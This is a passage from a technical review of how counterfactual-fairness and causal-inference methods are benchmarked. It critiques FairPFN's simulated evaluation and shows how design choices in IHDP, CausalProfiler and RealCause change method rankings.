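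Exempting a variable can also allow more paths than intended. Okanović and colleagues allow a path if it contains at least one exempt variable. Exempting education for salary therefore allows both the path from sex to education to salary and the longer path from sex to education to employment to salary.

Dutta and colleagues give a more troubling example. A coding test score equals skill plus 1 for members of one gender, and an aptitude test score equals skill alone. A predictor subtracts the aptitude score from the coding score, which leaves only gender. Every path from gender to the prediction runs through the coding test, so a rule that exempts that test detects no unfairness, even though the ordinary AE is 1 for everyone. A benchmark should therefore report the ordinary AE alongside any path-specific one and list the exempt variables.

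Dutta and colleagues propose a measure based on information theory that does count this case as unfair. They also prove that no measure computed only from the distribution of the observed data can meet all their conditions, so their measure requires the causal model, as the AE does.

### Accuracy, other attributes and harm

A predictor can have a perfect AE and still rank applicants worse than random. In the hiring model, 0.5 + 0.2A − 0.1X simplifies to 0.5 − 0.1U, which gives the lowest predictions to the most skilled applicants. Its AE is 0, but its AUC against the fair label is also 0, the worst possible value.

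The AE also covers only the attribute the researcher switches. Robertson and colleagues tested FairPFN on law school data with race as the protected attribute. FairPFN reduced the influence of race, but its predictions were more strongly correlated with sex than those of an ordinary model. Further tests confirmed that FairPFN does not remove the effects of attributes other than the specified one.

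Checking several attributes one at a time can miss their combined effect on a person. Suppose a predictor outputs 0.7 for people who have both A = 1 and B = 1, where B is a second protected attribute, and 0.4 for everyone else. Someone with A = 0 and B = 0 has an AE of 0 for either attribute alone but 0.30 when both change. The AE is nonzero for people who already have one of the two attributes, so the mean would reveal a problem but would not identify everyone affected.

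Finally, the AE measures changes in a number, not in anyone's welfare. An AE of 0.30 could come from a model that chooses which advertisement a person sees or from one that decides whether a hospital keeps them in intensive care. Because the AE is an absolute value, it also doesn't show who benefits. Researchers should report how many people in each group would gain and how many would lose, and describe what the decision means for them.

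Silva discusses a harder case, in which a business owner applies for a loan in a community prejudiced against the owner's ethnic group. A counterfactually fair prediction would not hold the prejudice against the applicant, but the prejudice would still make the business more likely to fail, and failure could leave the applicant struggling with debt. Silva suggests sharing this risk, for example through government or charity funds. That seems better than refusing the loan, but whether a fair prediction helps the applicant then depends on the terms of the loan, which the AE does not measure.

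### Which noise to hold fixed

Redrawing a person's skill when switching the attribute is a mistake because it creates a different person. Other noise, such as luck on the day of a test or a random number the predictor draws, is less clearly part of the person.

Silva notes, as do Dutta and colleagues, that a predictor that accepts people by tossing a coin is counterfactually fair. If the benchmark reuses each person's toss after switching the attribute, no decision flips. If it uses a new toss, about half the decisions flip, although the attribute has no influence on them.

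Reusing the random numbers does not settle every case. Suppose a predictor accepts members of group 0 with probability 0.3 and members of group 1 with probability 0.5. Three programs could do this with a random number r between 0 and 1.

| Random numbers | Accept in group 0 if | Accept in group 1 if | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same r for both versions | r < 0.3 | r < 0.5 | 20% |
| New r for each version | r < 0.3 | r < 0.5 | 50% |
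| Same r for both versions | r < 0.3 | r > 0.5 | 80% |

The acceptance probabilities are identical in all three cases and differ by 0.20 between the groups. For a randomised predictor, it is therefore best to compute the AE from the probabilities, holding the person's own noise terms fixed. A researcher who also reports flips should explain how the program draws its random numbers.

The same choice arises with language models, which generate text by picking each token (a word or part of a word) at random from weighted options. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) describes how to use the same noise for the original text and its counterfactual version, and uses this method to detect bias. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) extends the idea to comparing two models that share one source of noise.

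Noise in a person's features is more contentious. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* considers a student whose homework suffers because of a distracting neighbour. The paper treats such disturbances as external to the student, so its counterfactual keeps the student's ability but redraws the disturbances. Under this approach, a predictor is fair if its predictions for students of equal ability have the same distribution in every group. *Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation* (2019) calls the stricter, unit-level requirement "strong counterfactual fairness".

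Suppose the hiring model's test score also includes luck L, which is 0 or 1 with equal chance, so that X = U + 2A + L. The predictor 0.1 + 0.15(X − 2A) then depends on skill and luck. The AE is 0 for everyone if the benchmark reuses each applicant's luck, but if it redraws the luck, half the applicants get a different value and the mean AE is 0.075. That 0.075 is misleading because the predictor is fair under both definitions. With redrawn luck, the researcher should compare distributions of predictions at each skill level, not single pairs.

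Conversely, Rosenblatt and Witter's predictor based on charm and height reverses every forecast when height changes, but it would pass a comparison of distributions if the benchmark redrew charm. Holding the noise fixed is the safer default in a simulator because it reveals differences that this comparison would miss.

Noisy labels raise the same issue for outcomes. In Plecko and Bareinboim's example, a company draws a random number for each applicant and hires a woman if the number is below 0.49 and a man if it is below 0.51. If the number is held fixed, changing an applicant's gender changes the outcome for only 2 percent of people. If a new number is drawn, the outcome changes for about 50 percent, almost entirely by chance. The base ATE is 0.02 either way. Nobody could tell from real hiring records which percentage is right, because the records contain only one outcome per person. A benchmark's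 documentation should therefore list which noise terms the program reuses and which it redraws.

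## A worked comparison: FairPFN on six simulated settings

Robertson and colleagues tested whether their network, FairPFN, can make causally fair predictions without being given the causal structure. They compared it with seven other methods on 600 simulated datasets, using most of the pieces described so far: simulated people, stored counterfactuals, fair labels, the prediction ATE and a Pareto front.

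### How FairPFN works

FairPFN is a prior-data fitted network, or PFN. *Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual Worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks* (Danisman, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a PFN as a transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) that is trained once, on synthetic datasets. It can then take a whole new dataset as input and return predictions in a single pass, without further training. FairPFN predicts fair labels rather than the ordinary outcomes predicted by TabPFN, the best-known PFN.

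Each round of FairPFN's training has five steps.

1. Draw a random causal model. Its variables sit in layers, and each layer follows from the one before by the equation z(P · Wᵀx + ε). Here x holds the values in the previous layer, W the causal weights, P a mask that deletes some of the arrows, and ε Gaussian noise. The function z is a straight line or one of two simple curves.
2. Pick a protected attribute from the first layer, so that it has no causes of its own. Pick the features from later layers and the outcome from the last.
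3. Generate a biased dataset. Run the model again with the attribute's outgoing weights at zero to get each person's fair label.
4. Split the people into two parts. Give the transformer the first part complete with biased outcomes, and the second part without outcomes.
5. Compare the transformer's predictions for the second part with the fair labels, and adjust its weights to reduce the error.

Robertson and colleagues repeated this for about 1.5 million causal models, which took roughly three days on one graphics card. The transformer never receives a causal graph or a fair label as input. On a new dataset, the user only has to mark which column is the protected attribute.

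What the transformer learns to approximate is an average over causal models:

p(y_f | x_b, D_b) ∝ ∫ p(y_f | x_b, φ) p(D_b | φ) p(φ) dφ

Here y_f is a person's fair label, x_b their recorded features, D_b the biased dataset and φ a causal model. A causal model gets more weight if it fits the dataset well (p(D_b | φ)) and if the training generator often produces models like it (p(φ)). When two causal models fit a dataset equally well but imply different fair labels, the prediction depends on how common each model was in training.

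### What training on fair labels guarantees

Even a perfect version of FairPFN would not always be counterfactually fair, but its prediction ATE would be 0. Fair labels do not depend on the attribute, so their average is the same in both groups. A predictor that outputs the correct probability of a positive fair label, given a person's features and attribute, therefore also has the same average in both groups. Since the attribute is exogenous, the ATE equals the difference between these two averages, which is 0.

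No such argument works for individuals. Suppose the company in the hiring model records only whether each applicant reached a score of 3. In group 0, everyone who passed has skill 3, so their probability of a positive fair label is 1. In group 1, applicants with skill 1, 2 or 3 all pass, so the probability for those who passed is one third. In both groups, the probability for anyone who failed is 0.

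| Skill | Prediction in group 0 | Prediction in group 1 | AE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Both columns of predictions average 0.25, so the ATE is 0, but the mean AE is one third because an applicant's skill can't be determined from the pass mark. It could be determined from the full score, and the perfect predictor would then have an AE of 0 as well. Successful training on fair labels should therefore produce an ATE near 0 in either case, and the AE is a separate test.

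### The six settings

Robertson and colleagues wrote six small causal models by hand, each with a different mixture of fair and unfair information.

| Setting | What influences the outcome, besides noise |
|---|---|
| Biased | Only the attribute, through a feature that it affects |
| Direct effect | The attribute directly, and a feature that it does not affect |
| Indirect effect | The attribute through one feature, and another feature that it does not affect |
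| Fair observable | The attribute, and a recorded variable that it does not affect |
| Fair unobservable | The attribute, and a hidden variable that the records make it possible to infer |
| Fair additive noise | The attribute, with the remaining fair information only in the noise terms |

The last three settings follow the three ways Kusner and colleagues proposed to build a fair predictor: from recorded variables that the attribute does not affect, hidden variables, or noise terms. They are also roughly in order of difficulty. In the fair unobservable and fair additive noise settings, every recorded variable is either the attribute or a consequence of it, so an analyst who dropped the attribute and everything it affects would have nothing left to predict from.

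In a 2024 workshop paper on an earlier version of FairPFN, Robertson and colleagues found that its predictions in the biased setting were often better than chance, even though the attribute is the only named cause there. People with the same attribute still differ in the feature because of its noise term, and those differences affect the outcome. Robertson and colleagues also credit the outcome's own noise, but that seems wrong, because the features contain no information about that noise and so it cannot help predict a new person's outcome.

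Each setting has 100 datasets, which vary in the strength of the attribute's effect, the amount of noise (a standard deviation between 0 and 1) and the number of rows (100 to 10,000). The row counts were drawn on a logarithmic scale, so about half the datasets have fewer than 1,000 rows and a fifth have fewer than 250. Every dataset also has a counterfactual version generated with the same noise terms.

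### Eight methods with unequal information

The competitors do not all start from the same data, and a reader of the results needs to know which of them had help.

| Information available | Method | How it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| None | Random | Guesses |
| Outcomes only | Constant | Predicts the more common outcome for everyone |
| Recorded data | Unfair | Fits an ordinary model to the features and the attribute |
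| Recorded data | Unaware | Averages the ordinary model's predictions over both values of the attribute, leaving the features as they are |
| Recorded data | EGR | Fits a model under a constraint on the gap between groups |
| Recorded data | FairPFN | Predicts the fair label |
| True causal quantities | CFP | Fits a model to unaffected variables, hidden variables and noise terms |
| True counterfactual records | Counterfactual averaging | Averages the ordinary model's predictions for a person's two versions |

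CFP stands for counterfactually fair prediction, and EGR for exponentiated gradient reduction. The name "Unaware" is slightly misleading because it usually means dropping the attribute's column. Robertson and colleagues used their own version because it removed more of the causal effect in the simulations.

Unfair, Unaware, CFP and counterfactual averaging all use FairPFN as their ordinary model, with a column of random numbers marked as the protected attribute. The random column has no effect to remove, so the network acts as a normal classifier, about as accurate as the first version of TabPFN. This is a sensible control because differences between these methods and FairPFN then come mostly from how they treat the real protected attribute.

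EGR does not share this control, since it uses boosted decision trees. Measuring accuracy by AUC also puts EGR at a disadvantage. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues, 2026) explains that EGR produces a randomised mixture of models, which gives up well-calibrated scores to satisfy its constraint. On 12 real prediction tasks, EGR lowered the AUC of boosted trees from 0.803 to about 0.70. So a large lead over EGR in AUC is weak evidence that FairPFN handles the attribute better.

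### Why averaging the two versions gives an AE of 0

Write x for a person's features under attribute value a, and x′ for the same person's features under the other value, a′. Counterfactual averaging predicts

C = ½ Ŷ(x, a) + ½ Ŷ(x′, a′)

Switching the attribute swaps (x, a) and (x′, a′), so the averaged predictor adds the same two predictions in the opposite order and the AE is 0. For the group 0 applicant with skill 1 in the hiring model, the score predictor's two predictions are 0.25 and 0.55, so both versions of the applicant receive the average, 0.40. Over all applicants, the averaged predictor equals 0.25 + 0.15U, which ranks people by skill alone.

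This argument holds even if the predictor is poor. Zhou and colleagues prove that the AE is 0 for any pretrained model when the counterfactuals are true. They weight by group share, which gives the same result as a simple average only when the groups are equal in size.

Unequal weights, however, must be assigned by group, not by whether a prediction is factual or counterfactual. If the analyst gives every person's factual prediction a weight of 0.7 and the counterfactual one 0.3, the applicant above receives 0.34 in group 0 and 0.46 in group 1. That difference of 0.12 is 40% of the original AE of 0.30.

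Unaware uses the same formula but keeps x in place of x′, so it changes the attribute A without updating the features. This is correct in the direct effect setting, because the attribute does not change any feature there, so Unaware and counterfactual averaging give the same result. In the other settings, the attribute does change features, and Unaware removes only part of its effect.

CFP and Constant also have an AE of 0 in the simulations, because CFP's inputs stay the same when the attribute is switched and Constant uses no inputs.

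### Effects on predictions

The ATE of FairPFN's predictions was mostly within 0.2 of zero. That margin is fairly wide, given that the openly unfair score predictor in the hiring model has an ATE of 0.30. The largest deviations from zero came mainly from datasets with fewer than 250 rows, where there is little evidence to separate a causal effect from chance. The spread narrowed steadily as the datasets grew.

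Robertson and colleagues also ranked the methods on each dataset by how well they removed the effect. Among the four methods with no causal information, FairPFN's average rank was 1.88, where 1 would mean always coming first. Unaware beat it in the direct effect setting, as expected. Among all seven methods, FairPFN's average rank was 3.0, but several of the others have an ATE of exactly 0 by design, so it could hardly have come first. Ranks also don't reflect the size of the differences, since a method that loses by 0.001 gets the same rank as one that loses by 0.1.

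When Robertson and colleagues sorted the datasets into fifths by base ATE, the Unfair model's prediction ATE rose in line with the base ATE, while FairPFN's stayed roughly level. In the top fifth, FairPFN tended to overcorrect in four of the six settings, all except indirect effect and fair observable. Its prediction ATE became negative there, so the group that the simulated world favoured did worse in the predictions. A table of absolute ATEs would not show this change of sign. More noise barely changed FairPFN's results but reduced the Unfair model's ATE, which makes the Unfair model look better for reasons unrelated to fairness.

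FairPFN also had a smaller demographic parity gap than EGR, whose constraint targets that gap. When the protected attribute is exogenous, the gap and the prediction ATE measure the same thing, so the smaller gap is not independent evidence.

### Accuracy, and which label it refers to

On a plot of absolute prediction ATE against 1 − AUC, FairPFN was on the Pareto front for 40 percent of the 600 datasets. This result mostly reflects accuracy, because counterfactual averaging and CFP both have an ATE of 0 and FairPFN's is rarely exactly 0. If the front covers all eight methods, FairPFN can be on it only where its AUC is higher than both of theirs.

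How impressive this result is depends on which labels were used to compute the AUC. Robertson and colleagues do not say whether they used the recorded outcomes, which contain the bias, or fair labels. The recorded outcomes seem more likely. The paper lists the fair causes, noise terms, counterfactual datasets and ATE as known quantities in these settings, but not fair labels. It also uses the same measure for its law school and census data, which have no fair labels.

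If AUC was measured against the recorded outcomes, a method could raise it by leaving some of the attribute's influence in its predictions, as the score predictor does in the hiring model. FairPFN could then be on the front in some cases because it removed too little of that influence. If AUC was measured against fair labels, the same 40 percent would mean that FairPFN often predicted fair outcomes better than a method that had every person's true counterfactual record, which would be remarkable. Reporting an AUC for each label would have shown which interpretation is correct.

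Counterfactual averaging had a lower error than CFP. Robertson and colleagues suggest that the two versions of each person implicitly contain the causal weights, whereas CFP has to learn them from the noise terms, and that their network works better with more observed variables. Zhou and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, averaging the best ordinary predictions, weighted by group share, gives the smallest possible squared error of any counterfactually fair predictor. This theorem is only a partial explanation because it concerns recorded outcomes and does not cover AUC.

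FairPFN's average rank for predictive error was 3.51 out of 7, around the middle. It predicted less well when Kenfack and colleagues ran the released network on 120 tasks from US census surveys. Its AUC was the lowest of any final model, at 0.695 compared with 0.801 for a recent version of TabPFN, although its parity gap was the smallest, at 0.043 compared with 0.121. Kenfack and colleagues scored every model against recorded outcomes, and they point out that part of the AUC shortfall is expected because FairPFN is designed to predict fair outcomes. Nobody can tell how large that part is from data without fair labels.

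### Distance from the averaging method

As a further check, Robertson and colleagues subtracted the predictions of counterfactual averaging from those of every other method. The next table gives the standard deviation of the difference in each setting.

| Setting | Unfair | Unaware | CFP | FairPFN | EGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.46 |
| Direct effect | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.42 |
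| Indirect effect | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Fair observable | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| Fair unobservable | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.39 |
| Fair additive noise | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| All | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.41 |

FairPFN's reported mean difference is 0.00, with a standard deviation of 0.06. The standard deviation is the useful figure here. The mean shows very little, because the Unfair model's mean difference is also 0.00. The Unfair model's predictions are too high for one group and too low for the other, and these errors cancel in the mean.

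For the Unfair model it has an exact meaning. Its prediction is Ŷ(x, a), so its difference from the average is

Ŷ(x, a) − C = ½ [Ŷ(x, a) − Ŷ(x′, a′)]

which is half the person's AE, apart from the sign. A standard deviation of 0.15 around a mean of 0 therefore corresponds to a typical (root mean square) AE of about 0.30.

The table gives only an upper limit on FairPFN's AE. Counterfactual averaging assigns the same C to both versions of a person, so FairPFN's AE cannot exceed the sum of its predictions' distances from C in the two versions. If those distances are about as large on the counterfactual records as on the factual ones, the mean AE is at most about 0.12, clearly lower than the Unfair model's. The workshop paper provides some direct evidence. It used the same six settings with at most 1,000 rows, and FairPFN's mean AE was competitive with those of CFP and Constant.

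FairPFN does only slightly better overall than Unaware, which needs no special training or causal knowledge. FairPFN's overall distance is 0.06 and Unaware's is 0.07, but Unaware has the smaller distance in two of the six settings. FairPFN does better where the attribute acts through the features, by at most 0.03.

The distance also doesn't measure unfairness. CFP has an AE of 0 in every setting, but in the fair observable setting it is as far from counterfactual averaging as the Unfair model is. Two perfectly fair methods can give high predictions to different people because they use different information.

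FairPFN's differences also have fairly long tails. About 1.9 percent were more than three standard deviations from the mean, compared with 0.3 percent for a normal distribution. In a dataset of 10,000 people, about 190 would have predictions far from the benchmark, and the average difference doesn't identify them.

### Limits of the comparison

All six settings satisfy the assumptions behind FairPFN's training data, which has one protected attribute with two values and no causes. Robertson and colleagues acknowledge this. In their tests with an attribute that had causes, and with several protected attributes, FairPFN behaved like an ordinary classifier and left the effect in place. Liu, Khalil and Goel (2026), in *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens*, also note the restriction to attributes with two values.

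Falling back on ordinary predictions is better than making erratic ones, but the user gets no warning. In the Broward County data, race is correlated with age, which violates the assumption that the protected attribute is exogenous. A user who marked race as protected could receive ordinary predictions and believe they had been corrected.

Danisman and colleagues observe that causal PFNs differ mainly in the causal structures in their training data. CausalPFN, for example, trains only on data in which the recorded features account for who gets a treatment, and its estimates are valid only under that condition. The simulated comparison shows that FairPFN can detect and remove an effect of the kind it trained on, but it doesn't measure how often real datasets contain such effects.

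Another test used larger causal models, with 10 to 200 variables. The parity gap stayed about the same while accuracy fell. These causal models came from the same generator used for training, so the test covers larger models but not unfamiliar structures.

The 600 datasets also come from only six causal graphs, so their number overstates their variety. If they are independent draws from the six settings, the 40 percent figure has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, but only as an estimate for more datasets from the same graphs. For a seventh graph, the relevant sample size is closer to six, and FairPFN's distance from the averaging method already varies threefold across those six, from 0.03 to 0.09.

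## How the design of the benchmark affects which method wins

FairPFN's results came from six causal graphs and one set of choices about equations, noise and sample size. The methods might have ranked differently under other choices, which can happen without anyone rigging the benchmark. Most of the evidence for this comes from tests of methods that estimate causal effects, not tests of fair predictors. It is still relevant because designers of fairness benchmarks face the same choices, and many fairness methods have to estimate causal effects first.

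### One changed equation

The Infant Health and Development Program (IHDP) benchmark is one of the most widely used tests of causal methods. It keeps 25 real features of 747 premature infants and simulates each child's outcome with and without specialist childcare. In published results, a neural network called TARNet had a typical error of 0.88 in estimating individual effects, compared with 3.8 for a causal forest, which combines many decision trees. Curth, Svensson and colleagues investigated the reasons for this gap in *Really Doing Great at Estimating CATE* (2021).

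Which method wins depends partly on how each estimates the effect. TARNet predicts both outcomes and subtracts one from the other, whereas a causal forest estimates the effect directly, which is an advantage when the effect is simpler than the outcomes. In the IHDP equations, the outcome without childcare grows exponentially with a weighted sum of the features, and the outcome with childcare is linear, so the difference between them is no simpler than the exponential. The causal forest's decision trees also extrapolate badly where the exponential is steepest.

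Curth and colleagues then changed one equation, keeping the infants, their features and the methods the same. They set the outcome with childcare equal to the outcome without it plus the straight line, so the effect became a straight line. The causal forest now came first throughout, and almost all the other comparisons between methods reversed too.

Averaging errors across simulations added a second distortion. IHDP is a collection of simulations with randomly drawn weights, and the standard deviation of the individual effects ranges from 0.04 in one simulation to 51.51 in another. A plain average of the errors therefore depends mostly on a few simulations with enormous effects, where neural networks do well. Forests do better where the effects vary little. The simulations that influence the average most also seem the least realistic, because childcare greatly harms some infants in them,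 which does not fit the original trial.

### Clues in the noise

Noise can reveal the causal order of the variables, because variance tends to build up along the arrows of a model that adds noise at each step. In the hiring model, skill has a variance of 1.25 and the attribute A has a variance of 0.25, while the score they jointly determine has a variance of 2.25. A method can then guess which variables come first by sorting them by variance, without any causal reasoning. Recording the variables in different units removes this clue.

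Ferdous and Gani (2026), in *Composable Causality*, tested how the scale of the variables affects scores in a benchmark of methods that infer causal graphs from time series. The leading method, DYNOTEARS, scored 0.99 on F1, a measure of how many arrows a method gets right, where 1 is perfect. A crude program that sorted the variables by variance and ran regressions scored 0.93. Ferdous and Gani then rescaled every variable to the same variance without changing the graphs. DYNOTEARS fell to 0.82, and its lead over the next-best method shrank from 0.23 to 0.05. The sorting program fell to 0.81, about the same as a version that used a random order. The scores of methods that ignore scale did not change, so the original noise settings had helped only some of the methods.

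A good way to test any design choice is to change one setting, keep the rest fixed, and see whether the ranking changes. Including a deliberately naive method, as Ferdous and Gani did, also helps, because a high score for that method reveals a shortcut in the benchmark. But changing only one setting at a time can miss important combinations. For example, a method might work with curved equations or with small samples, but not with both at once.

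Some benchmark design choices cannot be neutral between methods. Poinsot and colleagues trained CausalNF, a neural network that estimates counterfactuals, on two causal models that produce identical observed data but different counterfactuals. CausalNF always learned the same model. It would therefore look accurate on a benchmark built from that model and badly wrong on one built from the other.

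Breaking a method's assumptions does not always increase its error. CausalNF assumes that each noise value can be recovered from the data. When Poinsot and colleagues flattened part of the noise function so that different noise values gave the same result, CausalNF's error fell from 0.127 to as little as 0.083. They argue that confusing two noise values is harmless when both lead to the same outcome. A benchmark that violates the assumption only in this way would make CausalNF look more robust than it is.

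### CausalProfiler's experiments

Panayiotou and colleagues used CausalProfiler, their random generator of causal models, to compare how well four neural-network methods estimate average treatment effects (ATEs). Each ATE is the average effect of one variable on another within a generated model, so the errors measure inaccuracy, not unfairness. For each type of causal model, they used 2,500 queries (five random seeds, 100 models per seed and five queries per model). The table gives the mean squared error, and each row changes one setting from the row above.

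| Equations | Variables | Records | DCM | NCM | VACA | CausalNF | VACA's failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 15–20 | 1,000 | 0.1530 | 0.4618 | 0.4209 | 0.4625 | 53.4% |
| Neural network | 15–20 | 1,000 | 0.0276 | 0.0111 | 0.0090 | 0.0160 | 5.0% |
| Neural network | 20–25 | 1,000 | 0.0267 | 0.0101 | 0.0090 | 0.0159 | 11.6% |
| Neural network | 20–25 | 50 | 0.0777 | 0.0097 | 0.0103 | 0.0359 | 0% |

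DCM, a diffusion-based method, has the lowest mean error on linear models and the highest on neural-network models. VACA, a type of autoencoder, has the lowest mean error on neural-network models when given 1,000 records. Adding a few variables has little effect. Cutting the records from 1,000 to 50 nearly triples DCM's error and more than doubles CausalNF's, but barely changes NCM's or VACA's. NCM's lead over VACA in the last row is too small to distinguish from chance.

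VACA's mean error of 0.4209 on linear models can include only the queries it completed. It failed on 1,335 of the 2,500 queries, mostly by producing invalid numbers, while the other three methods never failed. If VACA tended to fail on difficult models, its mean leaves out hard queries that count toward the other methods' means. A fairer comparison would score all four methods on the queries VACA completed and report its failure rate next to the result.

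When Ferdous and Gani first ran their benchmark, a programming defect made one of their methods crash 171 times. After fixing the defect, they concluded that the crashes had biased the method's earlier scores upwards.

DCM's mean on linear models has the opposite problem. Its worst error was 33.98, which by itself would produce a standard deviation of about 1.52 across 500 causal models, close to the reported 1.53. This match suggests that Panayiotou and colleagues recorded one error per model. If so, one model contributed about 0.068 of the mean of 0.153, and without it the mean would be about 0.085. DCM would then be even further ahead for most users, but with a small risk of a very large error.

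The errors in the first row are also much larger than those in the others, but this does not prove that linear models are harder. Panayiotou and colleagues suggest that neural-network methods suit neural-network equations, and that small random networks tend to produce smooth functions that are easy to learn. The true effects may also be smaller in the neural-network models, and squared error depends on the size of the quantity being estimated. NCM does as well with 50 records as with 1,000, as one would expect of a method that estimates values near zero when most effects are tiny. Including a method that always outputs zero would show whether this is the explanation.

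Hidden variables caused a larger failure. CausalNF's mean error on a linear model was 0.55 when every variable was visible and about 2.7 trillion when 60 percent were hidden. The second mean is so large because 14 models produced errors above 1,000. A box plot of the same results looks normal because it shows the middle of the distribution. DeCaFlow, a method designed for hidden variables, had a mean error of 0.34, but it received the full causal graph, including the hidden variables.

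Panayiotou and colleagues also compared methods for inferring causal graphs. DirectLiNGAM made the fewest mistakes on graphs of 10 to 20 variables with 1,000 records, and the most on graphs of 30 to 50 variables with 50 records. Because the researchers changed several settings at once, it is unclear whether the larger graphs or the smaller samples caused the reversal. An algorithm called PC made the fewest mistakes on the larger graphs, but it still averaged 146 on graphs with about 120 arrows, while a program that drew no arrows would have made about 120.

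### Realistic data and the RealCause retest

A benchmark designer can fit a simulator to real records rather than specify every relationship by hand. *RealCause* (Neal, Huang and Raghupathi, 2020) takes people's features from an existing dataset and trains neural networks to generate the treatment and the outcome. These networks can then generate each person's outcome with and without the treatment. Neal and colleagues used statistical tests to check whether the generated data could be told apart from the original.

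They also fitted RealCause to IHDP, where the true effects are known. The true ATE was 4.02 and the fitted model's was 4.19, an error of 0.17. Poinsot and colleagues reproduced this result and repeated the procedure under other conditions.

| Test of RealCause on IHDP | Error in the ATE |
|---|---|
| Published result, one seed and one realisation | 0.17 |
| Same realisation, 20 seeds | 0.38 on average, 1.77 at worst |
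| One seed, 100 realisations | 0.95 on average, 9.45 at worst |

Each IHDP realisation is a simulation with its own randomly drawn weights. Poinsot and colleagues also ran all 100 realisations with 20 seeds each. The average error was above 1 for 19 realisations and never as low as the published 0.17. The largest average error was 6.2, for a realisation whose true ATE was only −0.6.

Neal and colleagues report a typical error of 51.5 in RealCause's individual effects on IHDP, more than ten times the ATE, and attribute it to having only 374 training records. An error this large is a warning for anyone using such a simulator to measure counterfactual fairness, which depends on individual effects.

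The statistical tests did not detect the problem. On IHDP, a simple linear model passed the same multivariate tests as RealCause, partly because the dataset is small. Poinsot and colleagues checked whether fitted models that passed a test of realism had more accurate average treatment effects than those that failed. The difference was statistically significant in only one of 100 realisations, fewer than the roughly five expected by chance. This makes sense because the tests compare observed data, and causal models with different effects can produce the same observed data.

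The retest undermines the claim that RealCause's stored effects resemble those in the original data, but they are still correct for the data RealCause generates, since they come from its own fitted networks. Poinsot and colleagues add that the method that ranks best on RealCause under one seed or realisation may be among the worst under another. They suspect that RealCause also favours methods whose errors resemble its own, but errors in the ATE are not enough to show this.

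### A test designed against a rival

Designers sometimes openly build a benchmark to favor one method. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* compares its method with Wasserstein fair regression, which gives every group the same distribution of predictions. In the paper's simulation, each person has an ability V, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The recorded feature is V plus noise in one group and −V plus noise in the other, and the outcome is almost equal to the feature. The most able people therefore have the highest outcomes in one group and the lowest in the other.

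The rival method ranks people within their own group and gives people with the same rank the same prediction. Ignoring the noise, a person with ability V has rank V in the first group and 1 − V in the second. At rank r, the outcome is r in the first group and r − 1 in the second, and the method predicts their average, r − 0.5. The same person's prediction is therefore V − 0.5 in the first group and 0.5 − V in the second.

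| Predictor | Prediction in first group | Prediction in second group | AE | Mean AE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | V | −V | 2V | 1.0 |
| Wasserstein fair regression | V − 0.5 | 0.5 − V | \|2V − 1\| | 0.5 |

The rival closes the demographic parity gap completely but removes only half of the mean AE. The paper measures unfairness with squared distances, so the remaining half becomes a quarter, which matches the figure reported for the rival, 0.25 of the ordinary predictor's unfairness. The new method reduces unfairness to almost zero, but its prediction error is about 18 percent higher than the rival's.

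Like Silva's counterexample, this simulation proves that equal distributions do not guarantee counterfactual fairness. It also shows exactly when the rival fails, and the paper acknowledges that the rival does better when the goal is parity. But the simulation cannot show how often, in real data, a feature rises with ability in one group and falls with it in another. The new method also receives each person's true ability, which the rival does not use. On law school records, which nobody designed to contain this reversal, the rival removed about 91 percent of the measured unfairness and the new method about 99 percent, and their accuracy was nearly the same.

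### Simulations or real experiments

Gentzel and colleagues (2019) argue in *The Case for Evaluating Causal Models Using Interventional Measures and Empirical Data* that researchers should test causal methods on real data from systems in which someone has intervened. They surveyed existing practice and consider it somewhat primitive, which limits what researchers can learn from their experiments. They ran such a test on software systems, which an experimenter can run repeatedly under different settings. The methods ranked differently on these data than on synthetic data.

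The paper was published at NeurIPS 2019, where some reviewers thought that sample size might explain some of the findings, though most considered the larger argument about what to measure more important. The concern about sample size is reasonable, given how much DCM's results changed with the number of records.

Poinsot and colleagues, by contrast, argue that synthetic experiments are necessary because no real dataset contains anyone's counterfactual outcome and only a simulation lets researchers vary one cause of failure at a time. They do not consider these experiments sufficient, since a simulation omits whatever its designer did not think of. They also want researchers to test generators like RealCause on fully synthetic data before relying on them.

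The two positions are closer than they sound. Gentzel and colleagues want to keep synthetic data, and Poinsot and colleagues call for more randomised trials paired with observational records. Each side is right about a different question. A simulation can show whether a method gives the correct answer when its assumptions hold and how badly it fails when they do not, but only real data can show whether those assumptions hold in a particular setting.

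Whether a test of a fairness method needs a simulation depends on the measure. Experiments that randomise the names on job applications can test an estimate of the names' average effect on employers' decisions. No experiment can show what one applicant's test score would have been had they grown up in another group, so a test of individual counterfactuals has to use a simulation. Curth and colleagues recommend combining several synthetic designs with a real dataset that comes close to showing outcomes both with and without treatment, such as records of twins.

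### What to declare

Poinsot and colleagues accept that every design favours some methods, and object mainly when this goes unnoticed. They ask authors to state five things precisely enough for others to repeat the experiment. The examples in the table come from their own plan for testing CausalNF.

| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| The set of causal models | Graphs without cycles, neural-network equations, noise spread evenly between 0 and 1 |
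| The set of causal queries | The counterfactual distribution of any variable after an intervention on any other, for a person in the training data |
| The set of training data | 1,000 observed records, with no hidden variables, selection bias or measurement error |
| The generation algorithm | How the program draws the settings, the graph, the network weights, the records and the queries |
| The resulting distribution | How often each kind of model appears, measured from samples if no formula exists |

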